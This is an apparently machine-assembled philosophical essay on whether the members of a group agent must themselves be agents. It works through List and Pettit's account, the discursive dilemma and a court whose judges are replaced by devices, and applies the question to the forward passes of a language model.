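# Must the members of a group agent be agents? Group agency, homuncular functionalism and the forward passes of a language model

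## What is a group agent, and what is a forward pass?

A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, that has views and goals as a single body and acts on them. Philosophers developed the idea for collectives of people, who have views and goals of their own before they join. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, raise the question of how much the idea depends on members having views and goals of their own. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and it runs one large calculation, called a forward pass, for every token. A long answer can look like reasoning even if no single pass reasons about anything. Is the sequence of passes something like a committee?

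The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of three colleagues, A, B and C, who are on their way to a conference in Chicago and have to decide as a group whether to take the train from the airport. They should take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, and they vote on each point.

| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
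| Quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take the train? | No | No | No | No by direct vote, yes if the three points decide |

Each colleague finds one fault with the train and so would not take it. But each finds a different fault, so the group votes two to one in the train's favour on each of safety, speed and scenery. If the colleagues vote directly on whether to take the train, they reject it, which conflicts with those three verdicts. If they let the verdicts decide, the group takes a train that none of its members would have taken.

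Suppose someone asks a language model for 27 + 48, and it writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1, 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so 75". If every number, word and sign is one token, commas included, the line takes nineteen passes. The pass that leads to "75" has the words "carry 1" among its inputs, so it need not work out the carry again. A reasoning chain is a sequence of tokens like this, which a model writes on the way to an answer. As with the train, many contributions produce the result. But A, B and C each had an opinion about the train, and it is much less clear whether a pass has an opinion about the sum.

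### When is something an agent?

The philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets three conditions for an intentional agent. The agent must have representational states (beliefs), which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states (desires or goals), which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. In List's example, he goes to the kitchen to get tea because he wants some and believes there is some there. He needs both the desire and the belief, since he would have no reason to go if he thought the kitchen had run out or if he didn't want any tea.

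The three conditions come from a 2011 book by List and Philip Pettit. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reads the book as treating them as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. List's 2021 wording is a little looser, since he asks for "at least" three conditions, though he then adds that to be an agent is to satisfy these three. The difference hardly matters for people and firms. It could matter for a borderline system that met all three conditions only on an undemanding reading, because a sceptic could then ask for more, such as Pettit's robustness test, which is whether the system's goal-seeking persists when circumstances vary.

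The conditions concern a system's states and what it does with them, not what the system is made of. List follows the functionalists in the philosophy of mind, who define a mental state by its function, regardless of what performs that function. He concludes that agency can run on different kinds of "hardware": biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots, and social in firms and states. He also suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one whose hardware is social.

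Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether a system meets the conditions, which he called the intentional stance. It involves treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals, and seeing whether that lets us explain and predict what it does. The test works for people, and also for firms and states, which economists and theorists of international relations model as rational actors. It fails for a volcano or the solar system, whose behaviour physical laws explain and predict better. Dennett holds that anything that passes is an agent and that there is no further fact to find. List treats a pass as good evidence, but takes agency itself to be a matter of having the states and the capacity. The two positions will usually lead to the same conclusion about a firm, but they could lead to different conclusions about a language model, since a program that learned from human writing may well write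 like an agent whether or not it has the states that List requires.

### Collections, joint actions and group agents

Everyone agrees that many collectives are not agents. List mentions the pedestrians who happen to be on the street at this moment. Attributing a belief or a goal to them as a group would explain nothing. People who act together are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from John Searle, in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance in that park, but only the dancers would be doing something together. Searle attributes the difference to an intention that each dancer has about what "we" are doing.

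Even so, the dancers need not form a further agent. List says the same of striking workers and of villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They bring about a joint effect and may share intentions, but only the individuals are agents. Organised collectives often rely on such joint action, and List claims only that joint action alone is not enough to make a group an agent.

A group agent in Pettit's sense is a new agent, distinct from each of its members, and its views can differ from theirs. The travellers show how. Their votes on safety, speed and scenery determine what the group does, but nobody could predict the outcome from their opinions about the train itself, which were all against it. They are a limited example, since they may never decide anything together again. The groups that interest Pettit let their past judgments constrain their later ones, so a committee that met every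 month and held itself to its earlier verdicts would be a better example.

Belonging to a group agent also differs from taking part in a joint action, because a member need not share the group's goal. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a graduate student whose physics funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student belongs to the larger body and does work that serves its aim, but cares only about a career, a family and the mortgage. Participants in a joint action are arguably committed to what they are doing together, and the student isn't. List adds that members may disagree, even bitterly, about the group's direction. This doesn't count against the group's agency so long as observers still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour.

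### From tokens to a probability

*SEED* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, writes a forward pass as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has around 250,000 entries in Google's Gemini, according to Sloan's *Where is it like to be a language model?* (2026). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through the layers of a transformer, the network design that these models use. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer before it and outputs an updated vector for every position in the sequence.

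Inside a layer, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) sets out, a step known as self-attention first mixes the vectors across positions, and a further step then transforms each vector separately. Self-attention is the only place where the tokens affect one another. For each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are again vectors. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values according to those weights. When a model generates text, a mask restricts the comparison to the position itself and the ones before it, so nothing flows back from later tokens to earlier ones. In the sum, once the model has written "2 + 4 +", attention is what could bring the earlier "carry 1" to bear on the last position. (Whether a particular model does its sums that way is an empirical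 matter.)

After the last layer, the program takes the vector at the final position and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. In an invented example, the pass might give "1" a probability of 0.97 after "2 + 4 +" and spread the other 0.03 over the rest of the vocabulary.

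The forward pass ends before a token has been picked. The sampler, which is ordinary code, picks it. *EAGLE-Pangu* (2026) gives the usual options, which are to draw a token at random according to the probabilities or to take the most probable one. The program then appends the token to the sequence and runs the network on the longer sequence. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024), this repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Sloan, a novelist and programmer, prints the loop as a short program in which a single line runs the network. He points out that the loop lies outside the forward pass, which cannot detect whether it is inside one.

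The network stays the same at every step of the ordinary loop, because its weights, the numbers its layers use in their calculations, don't change while the model writes an answer. Training set these weights by adjusting them to give a high probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text.

### The loop and its cache

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product with one factor for each token:

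$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model answers 27 + 48 straight away, digit by digit. It assigns "7" a probability of 0.9, then "5" a probability of 0.8 given the 7, then the end token a probability of 0.95. The probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Each factor comes from a forward pass whose inputs include the tokens so far but not the probabilities assigned to them. If the sampler draws a token with a probability of only 0.1, later passes process it exactly as they would have if it had been the most likely token.

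The product rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences, however the sequences are produced, so we cannot use it to infer what happens inside a forward pass. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn against what they call the re-description fallacy. Describing a model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication is accurate, but it cannot settle a debate about causal mechanisms. The question of whether the passes resemble committee members is partly about causal mechanisms.

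A program that followed the loop literally would push the prompt and the eighteen earlier tokens through every layer again to get the nineteenth token of the sum. The mask makes this repetition unnecessary. Earlier positions never draw on later ones, so a new token does not change their keys and values, and the program can store them in the KV cache (K for key, V for value). *Moment-KV* (2026) accordingly divides generation into two phases. First, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. Then each step processes only the newest token, adds its key and value to the cache, and compares its query with every key there.

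The cache saves computation but takes up more memory with each token. According to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), the computation for each new step grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a full recalculation would grow with its square. At a thousand tokens, the model computes one row of a thousand attention weights instead of a thousand-by-thousand grid.

Rounding aside, a model gives the same probabilities with or without a cache, only more slowly without one. Sloan concludes from this that the cache is ordinary computing, external to the forward pass, which for him is "the model". *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes the same computation as a process with a memory. The cache is its memory state, and at each step the old state and the newest token together determine the new state and the next set of probabilities. Both descriptions give the same probabilities,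 but the first suggests counting many runs of one fixed function, each with the whole text as its input, while the second suggests counting one process that moves from state to state.

### What "group agency requires agents" could mean

The agential-member requirement is that the members of a group agent must themselves be agents. If that is right and a forward pass has no beliefs or goals, then a reasoning chain is not a group agent. But people could mean quite different things by this requirement, and what follows for language models depends on which they mean.

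They could be making a point about the word "group". If a group is by definition a number of agents, then a collection of non-agents can't be a group agent, much as one person can't be a choir. This leaves open whether the collection as a whole has beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them. On this reading, a reasoning chain could fail to be a group agent and still be some other sort of agent, and the remaining dispute would be mostly about terminology.

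Or they could be making a claim about what holds a group together. The three travellers reach a consistent group view only if they stick to a procedure whose result each of them personally rejects. They might do so because each wants the group to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises this as a worry about group minds, because if the members' intentions fully explain what the group does, there may be no need for a group mind. Someone who believes in group agents could instead conclude that only members with aims could keep such an agent going. A counterexample to this explanatory reading would be a collective that meets List's conditions but relies on something other than its members' aims, such as a fixed program, to keep it in order.

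The most demanding version holds that any agent made up of parts, whether or not anyone would call it a group, must have parts that are agents. If that is right, and passes are not agents, then a reasoning chain that consists of passes is not an agent. Someone who thinks of the passes as successive states of one process could reply that they are not its parts. The claim also applies to animals and robots, which List counts as agents. Animals consist of cells, and robots of motors and circuits, so anyone who accepts both the claim and his examples must hold that some of their parts are agents.

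## Why do theories of group agency assume members who are agents?

Philosophers who write about group agents nearly always have people in mind, and people are agents before they join a group. A theory can therefore include the agential-member requirement without much argument. The requirement may be part of the definition of a group, the account of how a group's views depend on its members' views, the explanation of what keeps a group on course, or a theory of how people share an intention.

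The requirement that members be agents has three readings, and what each of these routes establishes depends on the reading. On the verbal reading, it is a point about the word "group". On the explanatory reading, it is a claim that members' aims hold a group together. On the compositional reading, it is a claim about every agent that has parts.

### Groups of people by definition

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, defines group agency as the agency that a number of human beings exercise when they combine to pursue shared goals across varied scenarios. He is thinking of companies, churches, political parties, trade unions, clubs and states. If this is what the term means, the members of every group agent are agents by definition. But the definition is narrower than a requirement that members be agents, because it excludes groups of robots, even though robots might well be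 agents.

Pettit does not think that every agent consists of agents, though. The cells of an animal are not agents, but they interact with one another and with the animal's surroundings so that the animal as a whole perceives, responds and updates its attitudes. Pettit calls the result an "organic" agent and denies that it is a group agent. The lack of agents among its parts affects only this label, and the animal still has beliefs and goals. Pettit's account therefore does not support the compositional reading.

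Pettit classes ant colonies and beehives with organic agents rather than group agents, even though a colony pursues goals and he accepts that the ants are agents in their own right. His reason is that each ant does its part more or less mechanically and has no discretion over it, much like a cell in a body. On this view, having agents as members is not enough to make something a group agent. Colonies differ from companies in how their members contribute, not in whether the members are agents. Pettit later writes of the "group agents" that insects form, but the difference in wording matters little.

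So the definition supports only the verbal reading. It implies that we shouldn't call a committee of simple devices a group agent, but it leaves open whether the committee has beliefs or goals.

### How members' judgments settle the group's

A more substantial argument starts from the idea that a group's attitudes depend on its members. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) hold that a group's capacity to act like an individual agent must supervene on the members' contributions, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something in those contributions differs. They want to treat groups as agents without making them mysterious. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) explains that Pettit is trying to avoid the view, which he traces to Hegel's influence, that some transcendent force animates a collection of people and turns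 them into a single agent.

The simplest way for a group's views to depend on its members' views is majority voting on each question. Thomas Hobbes thought a group could let the majority speak for it in this way. Pettit's counterexample works like the travellers' vote on the train, but needs only three connected propositions: p, q, and "p and q". Let p be "the bridge will bear the lorry" and q be "the road beyond it is clear".

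| | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| q | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p and q | No | Yes | No | No |

Each voter is consistent. A thinks the road is blocked, C thinks the bridge is weak, and B thinks both are fine. But a majority accepts that the bridge will bear the lorry, a majority accepts that the road is clear, and a majority denies that both are true. A group acting on these three verdicts would have grounds both to send the lorry and to keep it back. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group cannot be sure that it will both follow its members on every issue and have a rational set of views. The dilemma generalises a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that a contract existed and a majority that the defendant broke it, yet a majority may also find that the defendant isn't liable.

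The problem is not limited to majority voting. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that no systematic method of combining judgments solves it in general while meeting some undemanding conditions. The three voters show why for the simplest sort of method, a rule that depends only on the number of yes votes, treats every proposition alike, and always accepts either a proposition or its negation but never both. When two people accept a proposition, the third accepts its negation, so the rule must give opposite results for two votes and for one. If two votes are enough and one is not, the group accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q", as in the table. If one vote is enough and two are not (a perverse rule, but a possible one), the group rejects p and rejects q but accepts "p and q". These are the only two possibilities, and both are contradictory.

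Pettit's solution is a straw vote. The members vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against their earlier verdicts. If it fits, they adopt it provisionally. If it doesn't, they find the smallest set of conflicting verdicts and discuss which to give up. A, B and C would adopt p and q, then find that their vote on "p and q" conflicts with those verdicts. They could give up their verdict on the bridge, on the road, on both or on the conjunction. If nobody will change their position, they fail as a group and may have to dissolve it.

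This changes what it means for the group's view to depend on the members' views. Write $J_A$, $J_B$ and $J_C$ for the members' complete sets of judgments, and $J_A(p)$ for A's judgment on p alone. On the proposition-by-proposition model, the group's verdict on p is

$$G(p) = f\big(J_A(p), J_B(p), J_C(p)\big)$$

so that opinions about p are all that matter to it. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group cannot generally work like this. Its judgments must depend on the members' sets of judgments as wholes:

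$$G = F(J_A, J_B, J_C)$$

This is holistic supervenience, which they call "setwise". Suppose the group votes on p and on q and infers its view of the conjunction from the results. It accepts "p and q", although only B does. If A then changes her mind about p, the majority rejects p, so the group must reject "p and q" as well. Yet no member's opinion of "p and q" has changed, since A already rejected it. The members' opinions of "p and q" therefore don't determine the group's opinion of it.

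With the straw vote, the group's view depends even less on the members' first votes. The ballots in the table are compatible with any of the four consistent outcomes, and Pettit describes the members' choice among them as innovative and relatively free. For the group's view still to supervene on its members' contributions, those contributions must include what members say and do when they reconsider, as well as their first votes.

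List and Pettit infer from this that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and cannot be predicted from them. According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), the inference is invalid. The lorry case suggests why one might think so. An observer who knows all the ballots on p and q, and knows that the group infers its view of the conjunction, can predict that view by looking at more than one row of the table. So a dependence can be holistic and still transparent. This dispute is about whether the group is anything over and above its members, and both sides can take it for granted that the members are agents.

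The mathematics of aggregation doesn't require members who are agents. It requires yes-or-no inputs that are consistent for each contributor. Three badly calibrated sensors in a greenhouse could supply them, if each reported whether the air was hot, whether it was humid, and whether it was both. Their majority reports could contradict each other, just as the majority judgments of A, B and C do. Someone might object that a sensor's report isn't a judgment, but even a contributor that makes real judgments need not have goals, and an agent needs both. So aggregation alone doesn't support any of the three readings. List and Pettit's members are agents because they are people.

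The repair is a better place to look for support, because somebody has to notice the inconsistency and care about it, but the case is still mixed. Under the sequential priority rule, which Townsend describes and Pettit also considered, a group takes connected issues in order and votes only on those that its earlier verdicts leave open. After accepting p and q, the group would record "p and q" without a vote. That guarantees consistency, and a clerk or a short program could apply the rule. But the rule is rigid. If the group takes "p and q" straight after p, the majority rejects it, and the group must then record that the road is blocked, although two of its three members think it is clear. Pettit objects that a rational agent who dislikes where its beliefs lead can go back and drop one, while a group under this rule can't. So a flexible group probably needs something in it that can reconsider.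 Pettit allows a separate committee to do the checking and even to dictate the change, which suggests that not every member needs that ability.

### Why members have to go along

Pettit brings in the members' aims mainly because of robustness, the requirement that an agent pursue its goals when circumstances vary. In his view, a sunflower that follows the sun isn't an agent, because the sun's changing angle is too slight a variation. He contrasts it with a simple robot that stands fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. The robot has only one goal, but it detects where each object is and adjusts its approach to the object's size, shape and distance.

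A traffic jam can block an ambulance as effectively as a gang that wants to stop it. But the jam is not robust to changes in circumstances, because the cars will not move to block another road if the ambulance takes it. Nor is it robust to changes in its inner workings, because nobody will send for replacements if half the drivers go home. A company would be robust in both ways. It finds another supplier when the first one closes, and it keeps to its business when the staff turn over. Pettit describes a group agent as having a basis for updating its attitudes that holds up "over changes in or of its personnel".

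People who act together on purpose may also fail the test. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff. We could only work out what such helpful individuals would probably think of. They share a goal and a plan for this rescue, but they have no "plan for making plans", in Pettit's phrase.

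For a group of people to have this sort of stability, its members need some disposition that depends on the group, such as a readiness to act on its decision because it is the group's decision. Suppose they bring only the attitudes they would have had without the group. If these happen to fit together, the group may look purposeful for a while, but the pattern depends on luck, and one resignation could end it. If they don't fit together, the group is liable to end up like A, B and C, with views it can't act on.

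The disposition need not be conscious in every animal. Pettit mentions a model of a foraging flock in which each bird moves towards any food it detects and keeps within a certain distance of its neighbours. The flock finds food across many environments, and no bird has to agree to anything. He doubts that people could form a group agent like this, because we think of what we do for a group as our own action, which others may blame us for and we may have to justify or excuse. He concludes that people can form a group agent only by acquiescing in the parts that its organisation gives them, and by accepting that others will play theirs. The step from how we think of our actions to how groups of people actually work is not conclusive, since people do much office work out of habit. But it is plausible that an employee usually knows what her habits add up to.

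Acquiescence can be grudging. It must be intentional, but only in the sense in which a climber who foresees the danger intentionally risks her health, though she would rather not. For Pettit, even a worker who takes a job to avoid starving counts as a member, provided she foresees that doing as she is told contributes to what the company does. Membership therefore requires little loyalty but considerable cognitive ability. The bottle robot is an agent, but it couldn't acquiesce in anything, because it has no idea that there are groups. So Pettit requires more of members than that they be agents.

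The members go along with a voice that speaks for the group. In the simplest case, which Pettit takes from Hobbes, the voice belongs to one person, whose words settle what the group thinks and wants. In most groups the members construct it through a procedure such as the straw vote. Such a spokesperson creates the group's attitudes rather than reporting ones it already had. When she announces that the company intends to deliver in March, the company comes to have that intention because its members are prepared to act on it.

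This lets a group commit itself. An individual who fails to do what she said she intended has two excuses, that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A group can't use the first, because its voice wasn't relying on evidence about the group's mind that could have misled it. Pettit calls such a statement an avowal. If there is enough to gain from being trusted, the group can also give up the second excuse, which makes the statement a pledge. It can pledge only intentions, because its beliefs have to follow the evidence. Pettit calls agents that can give and take assurances in this way "conversable", meaning that other people can address them, question them and hold them to what they have said. He grants that, strictly speaking, a group might be an agent without commitment helping to make it one, but he thinks the capacity for commitment inevitably comes with group agency and is probably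 essential for the work that groups do.

This is the best support so far for the explanatory reading, but only for groups of human beings. Pettit asks how *we* come to form group agents if nothing organizes us without our knowledge, and his examples of ants and bees show that a collective can keep pursuing its goals by other means. The program that runs a language model doesn't need a forward pass's agreement to append the next token. The argument would apply to non-human collectives only if robustness required acquiescence, and Pettit doesn't believe it does.

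Pettit does give the members' minds one further role. No group states all its beliefs. If a group has declared that p, and that if p then q, we expect it to conclude that q, and Pettit traces this ultimately to an unvoiced belief that all the members have. People bring to a group ordinary good sense that nobody writes into the rules. If the members had none, the group's organisation would have to supply it, which is a practical difficulty and may be a severe one.

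### What sharing an intention takes

Theories of joint action require more of the individual participants. Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of individual planning. In his standard example, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that this happen through both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. To intend that something happen, one must want it and be in a position to do something about it. The participants therefore have to be planners, who can settle in advance what they will do and adjust their plans to someone else's.

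Margaret Gilbert thinks that such an account leaves out what the participants owe each other. When two people go for a walk together, each has openly expressed readiness to commit with the other to walking as a body, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. If one of them walks off without a word, the other has the standing to object. Participants must therefore be able to bind themselves and understand that they have done so. This commitment is normative, unlike the pledges that Pettit describes, which work by giving people more to lose if they go back on their word.

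Raimo Tuomela's basic notion is the we-attitude. A person has one if she holds some attitude, believes that the others in the group hold it, and believes that they mutually believe this. So a participant needs beliefs about what other people believe. Someone who acts in what Tuomela calls the we-mode acts as a member of the group and for its reasons, even if she also has private reasons for the same act.

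List and Pettit use a pared-down account of joint intention, which Townsend sets out. Each individual intends that they together promote some purpose, and intends to play a part in it. Each forms these intentions because they believe the others have formed similar ones, and all of them are aware of this. Even on this account, only something with beliefs and intentions could take part.

For joint action, then, the explanatory reading looks right, and the requirement is if anything too weak. But a joint action doesn't create a group agent, as the example of the people on the beach shows. Theories of joint action would bear on group agents only if joint action were needed to set one up or keep it going. Pettit thinks that people make themselves into group agents by acting jointly, but Townsend argues that this is circular.

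### Can a group make itself into an agent?

Pettit has written that group agents are "made, not born". Townsend asks who makes them. If a collection of people must reason as a unit to become an agent, it seems it must already be one. He compares the problem to Hegel's question of who should frame a people's constitution. If the framers are only a heap of individuals, they lack the unity to frame one, and if they are already a people, they don't need to.

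The circle threatens at two points, the first of which is the pressure to be consistent. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Viewers A and B want the diving, but A would drop only *Mad Men* and B would drop only *Game of Thrones*. C wants to keep both. So one majority wants to drop one of the programmes, another wants to keep *Game of Thrones*, and a third wants to keep *Mad Men*. This resembles the inconsistent court, but a different pair of viewers makes up each majority, so nobody has contradicted themselves and the viewers merely disagree. If inconsistency is a problem only for a body that is already a single agent, it can't be what leads people to become one.

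Pettit can reply that judges, unlike viewers, have a purpose. They must award damages or refuse them, and they can't do that on contradictory findings. This need not be circular, because the purpose can be a joint intention of the kind just described, rather than an intention of the court itself. Such a joint intention is a matter of what each judge intends and believes, so each judge has her own reason to keep the findings consistent. Townsend largely accepts this reply. He adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the scheduling problem would become theirs.

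He is less happy with the next step, in which the members respond to the pressure. In a paper with David Schweikard, Pettit proposed that they do so through a series of joint actions. They set common goals and a procedure for identifying further ones. They adopt a body of judgments to guide action, with procedures for developing it, and they decide who will act for the group on each occasion. None of this requires a group agent to exist beforehand.

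Townsend objects that members can't intelligibly intend the part they would have to play. He compares this to hoping to discover by accident that a partner is unfaithful. One can wish for this, and it could happen, but one can't intend to bring it about, because then it wouldn't be an accident. In the same way, he argues, a person who thinks and acts for the group performs the group's action and not her own, and so becomes part of its "subpersonal machinery". The straw vote creates a further problem for Pettit. Pettit distinguishes being rational, which a simple creature's design can secure, from reasoning, by which a creature deliberately improves its own rationality. If individuals control their own reasoning, then presumably the group controls the straw vote, and it must exist as an agent to do so. Townsend tentatively suggests instead that a group's standing as an agent depends partly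 on recognition by others in a wider community.

The comparison with the accident seems weak, because a discovery can't be accidental if it is planned, but people can plan to follow a voting procedure and still follow it. Two firms that agree to binding arbitration intend to abide by a ruling that neither can foresee and that one of them will dislike. Pettit's later notion of acquiescence fits this well, since a member can knowingly play her part without wanting the particular result. The point about the straw vote is more serious, but it holds only if the group has to be in control from the first vote. Three people could follow the procedure once as a joint action, and keep following it until a stable pattern of judgments counted as the group's own. Townsend's alternative has precedents too, since people sometimes become trustworthy because others trust them. But if the group's organisation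 hasn't yet made it an agent, it is unclear what the others are recognising.

If the joint-action reply works, it gives the explanatory reading some support, because the founders' intentions then help explain why a group agent exists. But founders need not be members. A legislature can set up a public body and leave others to staff it, and an engineer can give a robot its goal without becoming one of its parts. And if Townsend is right that members who reason for a group serve as its machinery, the group's reasoning does not draw on their agency in the way the requirement suggests, even though they are all agents in their own lives.

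## Could a group agent have members that are not agents?

Townsend worries that people who reason for a group become part of its machinery. If they do, perhaps actual machinery could take their place. Suppose a company replaced all its staff with software and went on buying stock, paying suppliers and moving into new markets. Something would still seem to be running the business, though it is less obvious that we should call it a group.

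### What functionalists ask of a member

List's three conditions for agency say nothing about an agent's parts. This follows from his functionalism. Take a court's belief that a builder broke a contract. A functionalist defines the belief by what brings it about and what it leads to, roughly like this:

> There is a state *x* such that evidence of a breach normally produces *x*, and *x*, together with a finding that the contract was valid, normally leads to an order to pay.

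A full definition would be much longer, and it would have to describe the finding in the same roundabout way. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. But it would not mention members, because then it could not also cover the beliefs of a single person, who has none. In the court, *x* might be an entry in the record that the judges treat as settled, and in a person it is presumably a state of the brain.

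When List describes group agents as AI systems with social hardware, he borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems, procedures and institutions that work like computations. Parikh was not thinking of group agents, but the term extends naturally to them. A firm combines information from many sources, has to keep the result consistent, and revises it when new information arrives. A driverless car does the same with electronics. List expects the boundaries between kinds of hardware to blur as organisations adopt more technology.

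His argument that group agents are real doesn't depend on their having agents as members either. The first premise is that we cannot make sense of what some collectives do unless we attribute agency to them. The second is that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that it has the property. Physicists have this sort of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. If we could explain what the staffless company did only by its goals and beliefs, the argument would apply to it as well.

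Still, List doesn't fully abandon the agential-member requirement. He writes that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act. He also says that group agents coalesce out of human agents, whereas humans typically design AI agents and put them into operation. People constitute a company but only cause a robot to exist. So he could accept that the staffless company is an agent and still hesitate to call it a group agent.

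*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* accepts that this functional model is wide enough to include a robot, but objects that it leaves out a group's normative self-conception, its understanding of what kind of organisation it is. This self-conception determines how the group ought to form its judgments from those of its members. A court that thinks it owes people reasons should presumably let its findings decide the outcome, while friends choosing a restaurant can just vote. If that is right, a group agent must meet more than List's three conditions. But the extra requirement applies to the group, and whether every member must be able to understand the group's self-conception is a further question.

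### Replacing the judges of a court

A court with five judges hears the builder's case. The builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges vote on those two points, and the court derives the verdict from the results.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 4 | No | Yes | No |
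| Judge 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Court | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, from the two findings |

The court finds the builder liable, although four of its five judges think he isn't. Judge 5 then retires, and the ministry of justice replaces her with a device that returns the votes she would have cast in this or any other case.

The court's judgments stay as consistent as they were, since the rule that derives the verdict hasn't changed. Like Pettit's bottle robot, the device can't acquiesce in anything. But the other four judges still acquiesce, and they now also acquiesce in counting the device's vote. If the court announces that it will give judgment in March, those four are still prepared to make that true.

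But the court has lost judge 5's arguments. Judges argue before they vote, and she might have convinced judge 3 that the builder broke the contract. A device that only returns votes can't do that. For the whole court to keep voting as it would have, the device has to supply her arguments as well.

When judges 4 and 3 retire too, devices hold a majority. If all three devices give the same answer on a finding, they outvote the two remaining judges. Those judges can still protest by writing a dissent, resigning or refusing to sign the order, which may embarrass the ministry, but they can no longer change the result by persuading a colleague.

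After the fifth replacement, the verdicts are still consistent and still match what the old court would have decided, but nobody is left on the bench to acquiesce or object. The court could still announce that it will give judgment in March, and people might rely on the announcement as they rely on a railway timetable. But the announcement wouldn't be a commitment in Pettit's sense, since five devices that return votes have no stake in being trusted. Clerks and bailiffs still have to carry out the court's orders, and one could count them as members. To exclude them, suppose that both parties pay a deposit in advance and a program pays it out to the winner.

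Does this court still have a goal? The devices vote exactly as the retired judges did, but the court no longer does the things that were the best evidence that it had one. Suppose the builder's file arrives without the contract. A court that aimed to settle claims according to law would ask for the missing pages, find a translator if they were in Polish, and reopen the case if they turned out to be forged. The devices return votes on whatever file they get.

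A defender of the requirement could argue that simple devices would leave the court unable to do much of what an agent does. Devices that did everything the judges used to do for the court, including noticing gaps in a file, arguing with colleagues and objecting to a bad procedure, might well meet List's three conditions. In that case the court would still have agents as members.

The solution is to give the extra work to the court's organisation instead of to any one member. One program could check files for missing documents, another could request them, and a third could compare new verdicts with old ones and send conflicts back for another vote. Each would do one narrow job, and none would need both a view of the case and an aim regarding it. Whether such a court would be flexible enough is an engineering question, but the bottle robot is already an agent with no agents among its parts.

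### Marionettes and look-up trees

A system that reproduces a court's verdicts is not necessarily an agent. Pettit denies that two kinds of imaginary system are agents, although they behave just as an agent would. One is a marionette, such as a brainless human body whose nerves receive radio signals from a computer on Mars. The other is a look-up tree, which stores a response to every possible sequence of inputs. His robustness test helps to explain why neither is an agent. The marionette's apparent goals would change whenever the controller's did, and a look-up tree could not work out a new way to reach a goal if a stored response went wrong.

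Each of these has a corresponding court. If the five devices were only terminals, and employees of a private firm in another city decided each vote, the court would behave as before. But it would be pursuing the firm's goals, so if anything here were an agent, it would be the firm.

Alternatively, each device could be a table with one row for every possible case. If twenty yes-or-no facts mattered to a verdict, each table would need 1,048,576 (2^20) rows, and with fifty facts it would need more than a quadrillion. Five such tables combined by a fixed rule are equivalent to a single table of verdicts, so the whole court would be a look-up tree. If a row of that single table contained a misprinted verdict, the court would give the wrong verdict every time that case came up.

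But a court with one such table and four human judges isn't a look-up tree. The judges can notice that the device's vote fits badly with last year's decision and discuss what to do about it. So the exclusion applies to the court as a whole, and a part that would fail the test by itself can still contribute to a system that passes. There is probably no exact number of judges the ministry could replace with tables before the court failed. It would depend on how much the remaining judges could correct.

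### Agents of other sizes

So far each seat on the bench has held either a whole person or a thing. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, argues that a group agent need not be made of whole persons. On her account, an agent is just a body of thoughts and actions held together by a commitment to rational unity. An agent with this commitment accepts that it ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what they imply, and rank its options transitively, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

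Human beings aren't born with this commitment. Rovane compares infants to what Harry Frankfurt called wantons, creatures that act on their desires of the moment and don't care which desires those are. People acquire unity through projects that need it, and the boundaries of an agent follow those of the project. A project may take in a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several.

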